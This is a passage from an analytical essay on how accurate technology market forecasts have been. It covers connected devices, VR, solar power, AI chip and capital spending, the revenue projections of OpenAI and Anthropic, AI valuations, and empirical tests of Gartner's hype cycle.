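Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies defined success. Kott and Perconti gave credit if any developed country had a system that had passed its trials, was on sale or was in experimental use. They also gave partial credit, and their ten judges all worked for the US Army. According to Coefficient Giving, eight experts rated each of the 1967 forecasts from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better. Mullins and Fye's group required the event to happen close to the predicted date. The allowed error grew with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year forecast, which may be why Mullins found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. A random guess would have succeeded about 21% of the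 time in her sample.

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, compared with less than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 87% accuracy, while those about technologies with mainly physical effects averaged 65%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, though they could not explain why from their data.

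The judges were mostly asking whether something existed, so these results don't mean that people can forecast the sales of a computing technology with 80% accuracy. Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and the size of a market is one of those effects. Similarly, only 18% of the economic forecasts Mullins examined succeeded, the lowest rate of her six subjects.

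Both Fye's group and Mullins found that events came early about as often as they came late. These comparisons cover only events that happened, so they are weaker evidence against a general bias towards optimism than they seem. In Mullins's main sample, only 236 of 423 forecasts had a date that she could compare with the prediction, and the calculation excluded the other 187. Some of those were about population or output, where a failure need not reflect optimism, but a forecast that a technology would appear by 1990 is a very optimistic error if the technology never appeared.

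*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is unusual in scoring technologies by their sales. Funk looked up the market sizes, mostly for 2015, of the 40 "breakthrough" technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. Four had passed $10 billion, 21 were below $1 billion, and seven were too vague to score. He also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had not picked, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

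The magazine had promised a "profound impact on the economy" without naming any amounts, so Funk chose the $10 billion threshold himself. His sales figures came from market-research firms, whose accuracy also needs testing. He was also generous in places, scoring "data mining" by the much larger market for "big data", which gave the magazine its only success above $100 billion. His most useful finding is probably the list of technologies the magazine missed, since the other studies mostly ignore such omissions.

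### Fifty billion connected devices

In March 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, set out a "vision" of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. *Ericsson CEO* (Mehta, 2010) reports that this included machines from pacemakers to cash registers, as well as consumer gadgets. Cisco, which also sells network equipment, published the same number a year later. *The IoT Myth* (Webb and Hatton, 2020) puts the actual number at 8.5 billion. Ericsson's figure was therefore 5.9 times too high, an error that compounds at about 19% a year over ten years.

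This comparison is inexact because the 8.5 billion was itself a forecast, which the research firm Transforma Insights made in May 2020 for that year. It also almost certainly leaves out phones and computers, which Cisco's 50 billion included. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) gives two estimates for 2016. Gartner counted 6.4 billion devices without phones, tablets and computers, and the research firm IHS Markit counted 17.6 billion with them. Adding the difference of about 11 billion to the 8.5 billion gives a rough total of 20 billion for 2020. Using this total lowers the forecast ratio to 2.5 and Ericsson's error to about 10% a year.

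By 2016, forecasters had sharply cut their estimates for 2020. The next table compares each forecast with the outcome that best matches its definition, assuming Ericsson meant to include phones.

| Forecast | Devices in 2020 | Phones and computers | Approximate outcome | Ratio | Error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2010 | 50bn | Included | 20bn | 2.5 | 10% |
| Cisco, 2011 | 50bn | Included | 20bn | 2.5 | 11% |
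| IHS Markit, 2016 | 30.7bn | Included | 20bn | 1.5 | 11% |
| IDC, 2016 | 28.1bn | Excluded | 8.5bn | 3.3 | 35% |
| Gartner, 2016 | 20.8bn | Excluded | 8.5bn | 2.4 | 25% |

The later forecasts, though more modest, were no more accurate than the famous one relative to the number of years they covered, and two were much less accurate. Gartner's forecast required growth of 34% a year from its own 2016 count, but growth from that count to 8.5 billion was about 7% a year. The outcome figures come from different firms, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they would have to be far off for the Gartner and IDC forecasts to have been accurate.

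Webb and Hatton blame the missed forecast of 50 billion connected devices on the belief that everything is worth connecting. A connected toothbrush, for example, has little value and adds cost and security problems. They still think 50 billion is plausible, but at a later date. Schnaars's critics defend the picture telephone forecast in the same way.

### Virtual reality, the metaverse and driverless cars

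In August 2016 the research firm IDC forecast that the market for virtual and augmented reality would reach $162 billion in 2020. In November 2020 it put that year's spending at about $12 billion. The forecast was 13.5 times the later figure, an error of about 92% a year when compounded over four years. IDC produced both figures, so differences in method between firms cannot explain the gap. Caution was possible at the time. IDTechEx recalls expecting slow early sales of headsets in 2016 because the hardware was limited and there was little to watch or play.

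Forecasts for the metaverse, a shared virtual world for work and leisure, are harder to score. Gartner predicted in February 2022 that a quarter of all people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026. Roblox, a gaming platform often counted as part of the metaverse, had roughly 150 million daily users in late 2025, and not all of them stayed for an hour. Citi estimated in 2022 that the metaverse economy would be worth $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, which can't be checked yet. Meta renamed itself after the metaverse, and in 2024 its metaverse division took in about $2 billion and lost nearly $18 billion.

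Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, so the ratio of forecast to actual robotaxis has no finite value. In 2015, Business Insider's research service forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, counting cars that could steer, brake and accelerate with limited help from the driver. Carmakers were selling millions of such cars in 2020, so the forecast looks reasonable under that definition, but it was far too high if "self-driving" means cars that need no driver.

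### Forecasts that were far too low

*The Economist* reported in 1999 that AT&T had asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s to estimate how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide by 2000. McKinsey estimated about 900,000. The actual number of subscriptions was above 700 million, so the ratio of forecast to actual was near 0.001. Later forecasts were closer but still too low. Vestberg told Mehta that many people in the industry had expected the world total to level off at 1 billion, but subscriptions had passed 4.6 billion by the end of 2009.

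In a more recent case, the International Energy Agency's main scenario in 2009 had the world's solar capacity reaching 244 gigawatts in 2030. Actual capacity passed that level in 2016 and exceeded 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Even with no further installations, the forecast ratio for 2030 would be below 0.14. The agency describes its figures as scenarios that follow from stated policies, which is a fair defence of a single edition but a less convincing one of the years of underestimates that followed.

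A phone company that believed McKinsey's forecast would have left a huge market to its rivals, and a government that relied on the solar figure might have planned power stations it did not need.

### What a list of failures cannot show

Selected examples can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose that firms publish a thousand market forecasts with no overall bias. A hundred are at least five times too high, a hundred are at least five times too low, and the rest are closer. A writer could cite the first hundred as evidence of foolish enthusiasm, or the second hundred to argue that experts always underestimate technology. Schnaars's sample was broader than a list of anecdotes, but he drew it largely from magazines and corporate studies, whose publishers had reason to prefer exciting predictions.

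A fair test would start with every forecast that a chosen group of firms published in certain years, including forecasts for markets since forgotten. The researchers would fix the definitions before looking up the outcomes and, where possible, take actual sales from company accounts instead of from the forecasting firms. They would also group forecasts by market, because twenty reports on virtual reality all depend on how the same market turned out and are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. They could then report the median ratio of forecast to actual sales and the share of forecasts with a ratio above 1, separately for new and mature products.

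Even this sample would be biased, because research firms are more likely to write reports about markets they expect to grow. The bias does not matter much to someone deciding how far to trust such reports, since those are the forecasts they will see, but it matters more for a claim about human foresight in general. The test of Techno Systems Research's forecasts is closer to this design than Schnaars's review is, because it covers the firm's forecasts for both old and new products, but one firm in one industry is not enough to settle the question.

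### Why forecasts miss

Sellers have a reason to exaggerate. Kahn observes in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting* that product managers tend to overestimate sales to get a product approved. Janna Anderson, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts on connected devices in 2013, told IEEE Spectrum that people with a financial stake were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions. Sellers can also inflate expectations by choosing which forecasts to quote. For the display film, the chief executive of Nanosys, which makes the technology, presented the $1.7 billion forecast rather than the $326 million one.

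Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to Vestberg, the phone companies underestimated their own market, even though they had as much reason as anyone to overstate it.

Forecasters also depend on one another and on the same sources, so agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Cisco may have copied its figure of 50 billion from Ericsson or reached it separately, but readers who saw the figure twice probably took it as confirmation, much as they did with claims about internet traffic in the 1990s. Research Rockstar, a market-research training company, notes that some forecasts rely heavily on what suppliers expect to ship. Even without copying one another, firms that ask the same optimistic suppliers will produce forecasts that agree and are all too high.

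Growth rates are another common source of error. New markets often grow quickly at first because they start from almost nothing, so a forecast that extends the early rate for a decade will usually be far too high. Influencer Relations describes how IDC repeatedly cut its forecasts for Itanium, an Intel server chip, over four years as the expected growth didn't happen. Solar growth, by contrast, continued long after cautious forecasters expected it to fade, because costs kept falling. A rule such as "fast growth never lasts" would have helped forecasters with Itanium but misled them about solar.

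Firms could learn from these mistakes if they published the accuracy of their past forecasts, but few do. IDTechEx calls its own comparison "relatively unusual" for a market-research company. It explains that definitions change and that old forecasts reflect the limited knowledge of their time. Both points are true, but firms could publish their scores and include these caveats. *CʳAᵖGR*, a hostile post on a forum for business buyers, claims that every firm that missed the 2023 figure for virtual and augmented reality has since issued a new long-range forecast without mentioning the old one. A forum post is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but buyers could easily check it by asking a firm for its forecasts from five years ago before buying a new one.

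## How forecasts for AI revenue and spending have turned out

Most of the AI forecasts from 2023 to 2025 that can now be checked were too low. Analysts underestimated spending on chips and data centres, and Anthropic underestimated its own sales by even more. OpenAI earned slightly more than it projected for 2025, then fell short of its own expectations in late 2026. Economists have so far measured only small effects of AI on the whole economy, but the best-known forecasts of those effects are for 2030 or later.

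### Chips and data centres

In July 2026 the research firm Creative Strategies reviewed forecasts that it and other analysts had made in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that they had not been optimistic enough (Bajarin, 2026).

One of the widest gaps is in AI computing chips. A June 2023 forecast put 2027 sales at $125 billion, and Bajarin now expects roughly six times that ($720 billion in one passage, $770 billion in another). But this compares two forecasts, and he warns that "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong". The nearest thing to an outcome is Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $75.2 billion in one quarter of early 2026, or about $300 billion a year at that rate. That revenue includes networking and complete systems, but they would have to make up well over half of it for the 2023 forecast to hold, even if no other company sold a chip.

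Wall Street analysts made a similar mistake about capital spending. Goldman Sachs (2025), in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026*, found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts on average expected spending by the largest technology companies to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% each year. In December 2025, their average estimate for 2026 was $527 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, puts the likely total for the top five companies at around $700 billion.

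The table below leaves out Bajarin's comparisons between old and new forecasts.

| Quantity | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-chip sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130bn | $165bn | 0.79 |
| All chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645bn | $630.5bn | 1.02 |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718bn | $795.6bn | 0.90 |
| Capital spending, 2024 | Early 2024 | Up 20% | Up more than 50% | Below 0.80 |
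| Capital spending, 2025 | Early 2025 | Up 20% | Up more than 50% | Below 0.80 |
| Capital spending, 2026 | December 2025 | $527bn | About $700bn, as projected | 0.75 |

These errors are smaller than those for virtual reality or solar power, but the capital-spending forecasts covered only a year. An error of 20% or 25% in one year is larger than the yearly error in Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion devices, even though the analysts were following a few companies that discuss their spending plans every quarter.

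Bajarin blames how forecasters defined the market. One forecast from March 2023 assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large models over the next year or two, and that this would add $10 billion to $15 billion to the AI chip market. Such forecasts left out most of the computing needed to run the models for customers, especially as agents that work through long tasks.

Higher prices explain part of the growth in spending. Bajarin expects the number of chips sold to rise by 25% to 30% between 2025 and 2028, and their average price to nearly triple. Spending can therefore exceed a forecast by much more than the amount of computing does.

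Some forecasts in his review were too high. In one survey, technology chiefs expected nearly every company to have AI in production by the end of 2024. Later surveys found that 30% did that year and 39% did in 2025. A 2023 forecast of about $150 billion in generative AI software spending within three years may also prove too high. Bajarin treats it as too low because he estimates $175 billion to $200 billion for 2026, but his estimate also includes services and computing. According to Blake, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, counted $37 billion of business spending on generative AI in 2025. That total would have to quadruple in a year to reach the 2023 forecast.

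Bajarin chose his examples from an archive, and his firm sells research to technology companies, so his review could overstate how often forecasts were too low. Goldman's comparison is better evidence on this point because it uses the average estimate for the same group of companies each year.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own projections

The New York Times, Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information have reported several projections that OpenAI and Anthropic made privately or gave to investors. The actual results come from a mix of financial accounts and leaks. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026). Quarterly figures for Anthropic in 2026 come from its amended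 prospectus, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

| Company | Projection made | Target | Projected | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | $11.6bn | $13.1bn | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | $12.7bn | $13.1bn | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | $29.4bn | Roughly $35bn (estimate) | 0.8 |
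| OpenAI | 2026 | Annualised revenue, November 2026 | About $62bn | About $50bn | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | Early 2025 | Revenue, 2029 | Over $125bn | Not due | – |
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | $2.2bn | $4.6bn | 0.48 |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $9bn | About $9bn | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $20bn–$26bn | $81bn in October | About 0.3 |
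| Anthropic | Mid-2026 | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn | $11.6bn | 0.94 |
| Anthropic | Mid-2026 | Annualised revenue, June or July 2026 | Over $50bn | Over $65bn in July | About 0.8 |
| Anthropic | Early 2025 | Revenue, 2027 | $12bn | Not due; passed in 2026 | Below 0.4 |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Revenue, 2028 | Up to $70bn | Not due | – |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Revenue, 2028 | $200bn | Not due | – |

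The estimate of OpenAI's 2026 revenue is a rough sum of the annualised rates that news outlets reported during the year. The projection of $62 billion for November 2026 is calculated from figures in a Wall Street Journal report, which Forlini (2026) relays in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. According to that report, annualised revenue ended November at roughly $50 billion, about 20% below internal expectations.

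Anthropic forecast its revenue well a few months ahead but badly over longer periods. Its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, as it had projected. By April 2026 that figure had reached $30 billion, above the top of the range projected for December, according to *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). In early 2025 the company's best case for revenue in all of 2027 was $34.5 billion, but it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

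Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of the same quarter in 2025, according to Nolan. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Outside analysts also underestimated the company. In June, Rolfes expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion, but Anthropic will reach $50 billion if its fourth quarter only matches its third. Goldman Sachs, which led the share sale, gave an investor a figure of $52 billion, but less than two months of the year remained, so this is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

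In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that in the "most likely world", Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By the companies' own figures, this has happened. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's was $50 billion a month later.

This comparison favors Anthropic because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense. A company that reports revenue net of such fees would record $80. OpenAI has two reported figures for September 2026, nearly $70 billion and about $50 billion, and Blake attributes most of the gap to this difference in accounting. If that is right, OpenAI's total under Anthropic's method would still be below $81 billion, but not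 by much.

The $20 billion gap is between two estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September, according to the headline and summary of The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Some news outlets instead described it as a cut to the company's revenue forecast for 2026, and Wilkins (2026), in *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink*, took it as a sign of weaker demand for AI. The November shortfall is better evidence of a missed projection because OpenAI measured it against its own expectations. The Journal's sources partly blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

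The table's thirteen rows provide far less evidence than thirteen independent projections would, because several cover the same period at the same company and both companies sell in the same booming market. Most of the projections became public through leaks, often while the companies were raising money, and those that didn't leak may have been less accurate.

### A $27 billion market

A 2026 edition of 360iResearch's report values the whole AGI market at $20.13 billion in 2025 and $26.88 billion in 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) shows that Anthropic's revenue alone exceeded the 2026 figure in nine months. With OpenAI included, the likely total for the year is around $85 billion. The forecast ratio is therefore about 0.3, even though the forecast looked less than a year ahead.

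360iResearch defines AGI broadly, so a narrow definition does not explain its low number. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as companies in this market, and it counts proprietary models, code generation and customer-service agents, which cover much of what Anthropic sells.

The growth rate is a more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17.7 billion in 2025, so the firm's estimate of $20.13 billion for the whole market that year was only somewhat too low. The firm then assumed growth of 34% for 2026, while the two companies' combined sales grew nearly fivefold. Its forecast for 2032 is $169.14 billion, unchanged from the edition that started from 2024. The two companies' latest annualised revenues already total more than three quarters of that.

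The other AGI reports were less accurate. The starting figures and growth rates from Dhapte and Roots Analysis both imply a market of about $7 billion in 2026. Their forecasts for the 2030s could still prove too high if prices collapse or the boom ends, but near-term errors this large give readers little reason to trust them.

### AI forecasts from 2015 to 2018

Some older forecasts were surprisingly accurate. In 2016 the research firm IDC predicted that spending on "cognitive" and AI systems would grow from $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020. In August 2020 it estimated that year's spending at $50.1 billion, which gives a forecast ratio (forecast divided by later estimate) of 0.94. But IDC's 2016 forecast for virtual and augmented reality was 13.5 times too high, so a firm's accuracy in one market is weak evidence of its accuracy in another.

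IDC's next forecast is harder to score because definitions changed. In 2018 it predicted $77.6 billion for 2022. In 2022 it published two figures for that year, $118 billion for systems in which AI is central and $433 billion for a much broader category. The forecast was too low on either measure, at 0.66 times the first figure and 0.18 times the second. The narrower category is closer to what IDC forecast in 2018.

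The research firm Tractica predicted in 2015 that sales of AI for business applications would reach $11.1 billion in 2024. Menlo Ventures counted $11.5 billion of business spending that year on generative AI alone, which hardly existed as a product in 2015. Older uses such as fraud detection and product recommendations would add to the total, so Tractica's forecast was probably too low. In 2016 the firm predicted AI software revenue of $36.8 billion for 2025, and by 2018 it had raised this to $105.8 billion. The 2016 forecast was almost certainly too low, but whether the 2018 forecast was too high or too low depends on how much ordinary software with AI features counts.

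PwC estimated in 2017 that AI would raise world GDP by 14% by 2030, which would require AI to add an average of about 1 percentage point to growth each year. The estimate can never be checked exactly, but world growth has so far been slower than before the pandemic. According to the International Monetary Fund, it was a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with an average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. AI may still have raised growth, since the pandemic, wars and higher interest rates all reduced it. If most of the gain had yet to arrive by the end of 2025, AI would have to add about 2.7 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030.

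### Measured effects on the economy

AI investment can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive, because building a data centre counts as output. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. This overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and because the United States imports many of its chips. A $10 billion purchase of imported chips adds $10 billion to investment, but statisticians subtract $10 billion for imports, leaving GDP unchanged. Furman also noted that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have helped other industries grow.

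Productivity matters more for PwC's forecast, and studies of particular jobs have found sizeable gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with access resolved about 14% more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled agents gained the most.

Gains like this shrink when economists average them over everyone's working week. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed US workers in late 2024 and found that those who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours, or about 1.4% of all hours once non-users are included. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported time savings of about 3%, but the researchers ruled out average effects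 on earnings or hours larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. Output could still have risen, since people could have done more in the same hours for the same pay.

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 company executives in four countries. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

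These studies cover 2025 at the latest, and AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of the models companies use now. Low forecasts of AI's economic effect could prove too low for the same reason. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated a total productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect, 4.6%, by the average cost saving, 14.4%. If AI takes on three times as many tasks with the same saving, the gain triples to about 2%, which is still well below Goldman Sachs' estimate of a 7% rise in world GDP.

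### Why high revenue does not settle the valuations

Anthropic's October prospectus gave a larger market size than the $30 trillion in earlier press reports. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in another instalment of *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the company valued the work of the world's knowledge workers, defined as their wages, at more than $40 trillion in 2025. The company's annualised revenue of $81 billion is 0.2% of that. Even very fast growth from such a small share is weak evidence of how much of the rest AI companies could win, or at what price.

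The consultancy Bain estimates that the AI industry will need $6 trillion of annual revenue by 2031 to justify its spending on data centres, according to Wilkins. If AI companies charged a tenth of the human wage for each task, doing all of the world's knowledge work would bring in only about $4 trillion. To reach $6 trillion, they would need higher prices, a large business in physical work, or customers for a lot of work that nobody pays for today.

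Revenue also has to exceed costs at some point. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm. Its net loss was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, pointing to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. In the third quarter, though, an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company attributed this mainly to expensive short-term computing, but also to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

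Falling prices threaten revenue even when customers use more AI. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to a ninth of its revenue growth. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. AI companies have kept sales growing by replacing their models quickly. Models less than six months old earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a year without a better model could cost it a lot of revenue.

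Some of the revenue also comes through companies that have a stake in the seller. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's sales rise by $10 billion without any outside customer paying for AI. Amazon can report a gain when Anthropic's value rises. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its holding by about $50.5 billion, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

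Rolfes estimated in June that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. Demand still appears broad. According to the prospectus, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and none provided more than 10% of revenue. Circular deals probably explain little of Anthropic's growth, but they make the companies financially dependent on one another, so a fall in AI spending would hurt investors, suppliers and customers at the same time.

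Even a profitable company can be overpriced. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that, revenue would have to grow from $81 billion by about 45% to 55% a year for four years. By August the company was reportedly considering a valuation of $2 trillion, which would require much more revenue.

The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ten-year return from buying Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that its revenue after 2027 grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. With 2027 revenue of $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11% to 14% a year. With $82 billion, the return would be 2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, two days after the newsletter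 published these estimates. For 2027 revenue to be only $82 billion, Anthropic's sales would now have to stop growing almost at once, as OpenAI's did in October and November.

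## What tests of the Gartner hype cycle found

Researchers who compared Gartner's hype cycle with other data found much less regularity than its curve of peak, slump and recovery suggests. People in the technology business often turn to the chart when growth stalls at a company like OpenAI. If most technologies followed the curve, investors could treat a slump in AI as likely and temporary.

### How Gartner draws the curve

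Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first hype cycle in 1995. Gartner divides the curve into five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as a possible breakthrough, attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. Early success stories then raise expectations to the "peak of inflated expectations". Experiments disappoint, some suppliers fail, and the technology falls into the "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", businesses learn where the improved products are useful, and on the "plateau of productivity", mainstream adoption takes off.

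*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives rough adoption levels for these phases. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted a technology when it starts up the slope, and about 30% have by the start of the plateau. Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to follow the curve because it reflects how people react to novelty, which varies little between technologies.

The hype cycle's vertical axis was labelled "visibility" in 2003, but Gartner now describes it as a measure of expectations in the English notes to its 2025 AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线*. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. For example, a fatal driverless car crash would increase news coverage of the technology while lowering what people expect of it. The axis also has no units, and Linden and Fenn put each technology on its own scale, so two technologies at the same height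 need not be equally visible.

Gartner's analysts start from the curve and agree among themselves where each technology belongs on it, rather than plotting measurements and seeing what shape they form. According to Linden and Fenn, the analysts rely mostly on the amount of hype to place technologies in the early phases, and more on performance and adoption in the later ones. Dozens of analysts may argue over the positions on a single chart. They try not to move a technology backwards from one year to the next, because that would look like admitting a mistake, though Gartner did move two AI technologies back in 2024.

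This makes the charts poor evidence for the curve. Every technology on them follows the curve because Gartner plots them nowhere else, and most pass through the phases in order partly because analysts avoid moving them backward. Testing the curve requires data from outside Gartner.

### What would count as a failed prediction

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. To test this, researchers need predictions that could turn out wrong. The model should predict that some independent measure of attention or expectations will rise, fall by a stated amount and then partly recover, and that the disappointment will come before most users adopt the technology. It should also predict how long the process takes and which technologies, or at least what share of them, will recover from the trough.

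Gartner's clearest predictions are about timing. On each chart, it estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau, in ranges such as two to five years, and anyone can check these estimates once that time has passed.

The general model is much harder to test because it allows so many exceptions. In Linden and Fenn's account, "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough and mature within two to four years. Normal technologies take five to eight years, and "long-fuse" ones take a decade or two. "Phoenix" technologies, such as AI, repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few buyers, and others go extinct when a competitor replaces them.

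Each of these labels reasonably describes something that happens, and together they cover success without hype, hype without success, and repeated hype with the outcome still open. If an analyst picks the label after seeing what happened, no outcome could count against the model. Linden and Fenn listed some early signs, such as dependence on new infrastructure for slow technologies. Researchers could test the model much more fairly by using these signs to assign labels in advance and then checking how many were right.

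### Tests against outside data

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 technologies on Gartner's 2003 to 2009 charts for the energy and utility industry. They compared the results for three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles, to measure visibility, and search requests, to measure user interest. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and proposed that Gartner express the curve as a mathematical relation so that analysts could calculate positions from data.

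Martin Steinert returned to the same 46 technologies with Ozgur Dedehayir in *The hype cycle model: A review and future directions* (2016). They again found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested that researchers keep studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but not necessarily with Gartner's model.

Both articles use the same technologies and the same three cases, so together they amount to one test. Three cases are too few to show how common the pattern is. Seven years of charts are too few to judge which technologies recover, since a normal one may need eight years and a slow one twenty. Solar power, for example, had most of its growth after 2009. The studies are stronger evidence that Gartner placed technologies inconsistently on its charts than that hype cycles don't happen.

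In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Van Lente, Spitters and Peine studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and also found that the pattern of hype varied a lot between them.

### Technologies that vanished

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful review of Gartner's old charts, so he wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped remarking on it, and "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view. It also showed speech recognition as nearly mature, decades too early.

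More than 200 technologies had appeared on the emerging-technology charts by then. Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve even somewhat predictably. His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". More than 50 technologies appeared for only one year. Of those that Gartner tracked for longer, about a fifth became obsolete before any mainstream success.

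The charts also missed major technologies. *Worth Reading* (2020), a networking blog's short summary of Mullany's review, gives as its first point that nobody noticed them even as they were becoming mainstream. Gartner has used the smartphone as a warning to new analysts.

A technology's disappearance from a chart is weak evidence that it failed, though. Gartner renames technologies, splits them up and drops some to make room for others. One of its analysts has described a three-year limit on how long a technology stays on a chart. Under that limit, a technology that needed five years to reach the plateau would be dropped before it got there, even if it followed the model exactly. Reviews of the charts can therefore show that Gartner rarely documents a complete cycle, but not how often technologies complete one.

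In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), *The Economist* tracked the technologies themselves. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates are right, about 50 of every 100 breakthrough technologies would fall into the trough, and 20 of those would recover. The other 50 would either succeed without a slump or never attract much excitement.

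These rough numbers illustrate how survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted, could make the hype cycle look more reliable than it is. Someone who studies the history of technologies in use today will find the 20 that slumped and recovered, but none of the 30 that slumped and stayed down. Recovery will then look like the normal next step, even though most of the technologies that slumped in this example did not recover.

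The curve has also had successes. In 1999 a Gartner analyst, Alexander Drobik, used it to predict a bust in online business, and the dot-com crash soon followed. Many investors would have saved money by heeding his warning. But people remember this prediction because it came true, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

### Where AI stood on the charts

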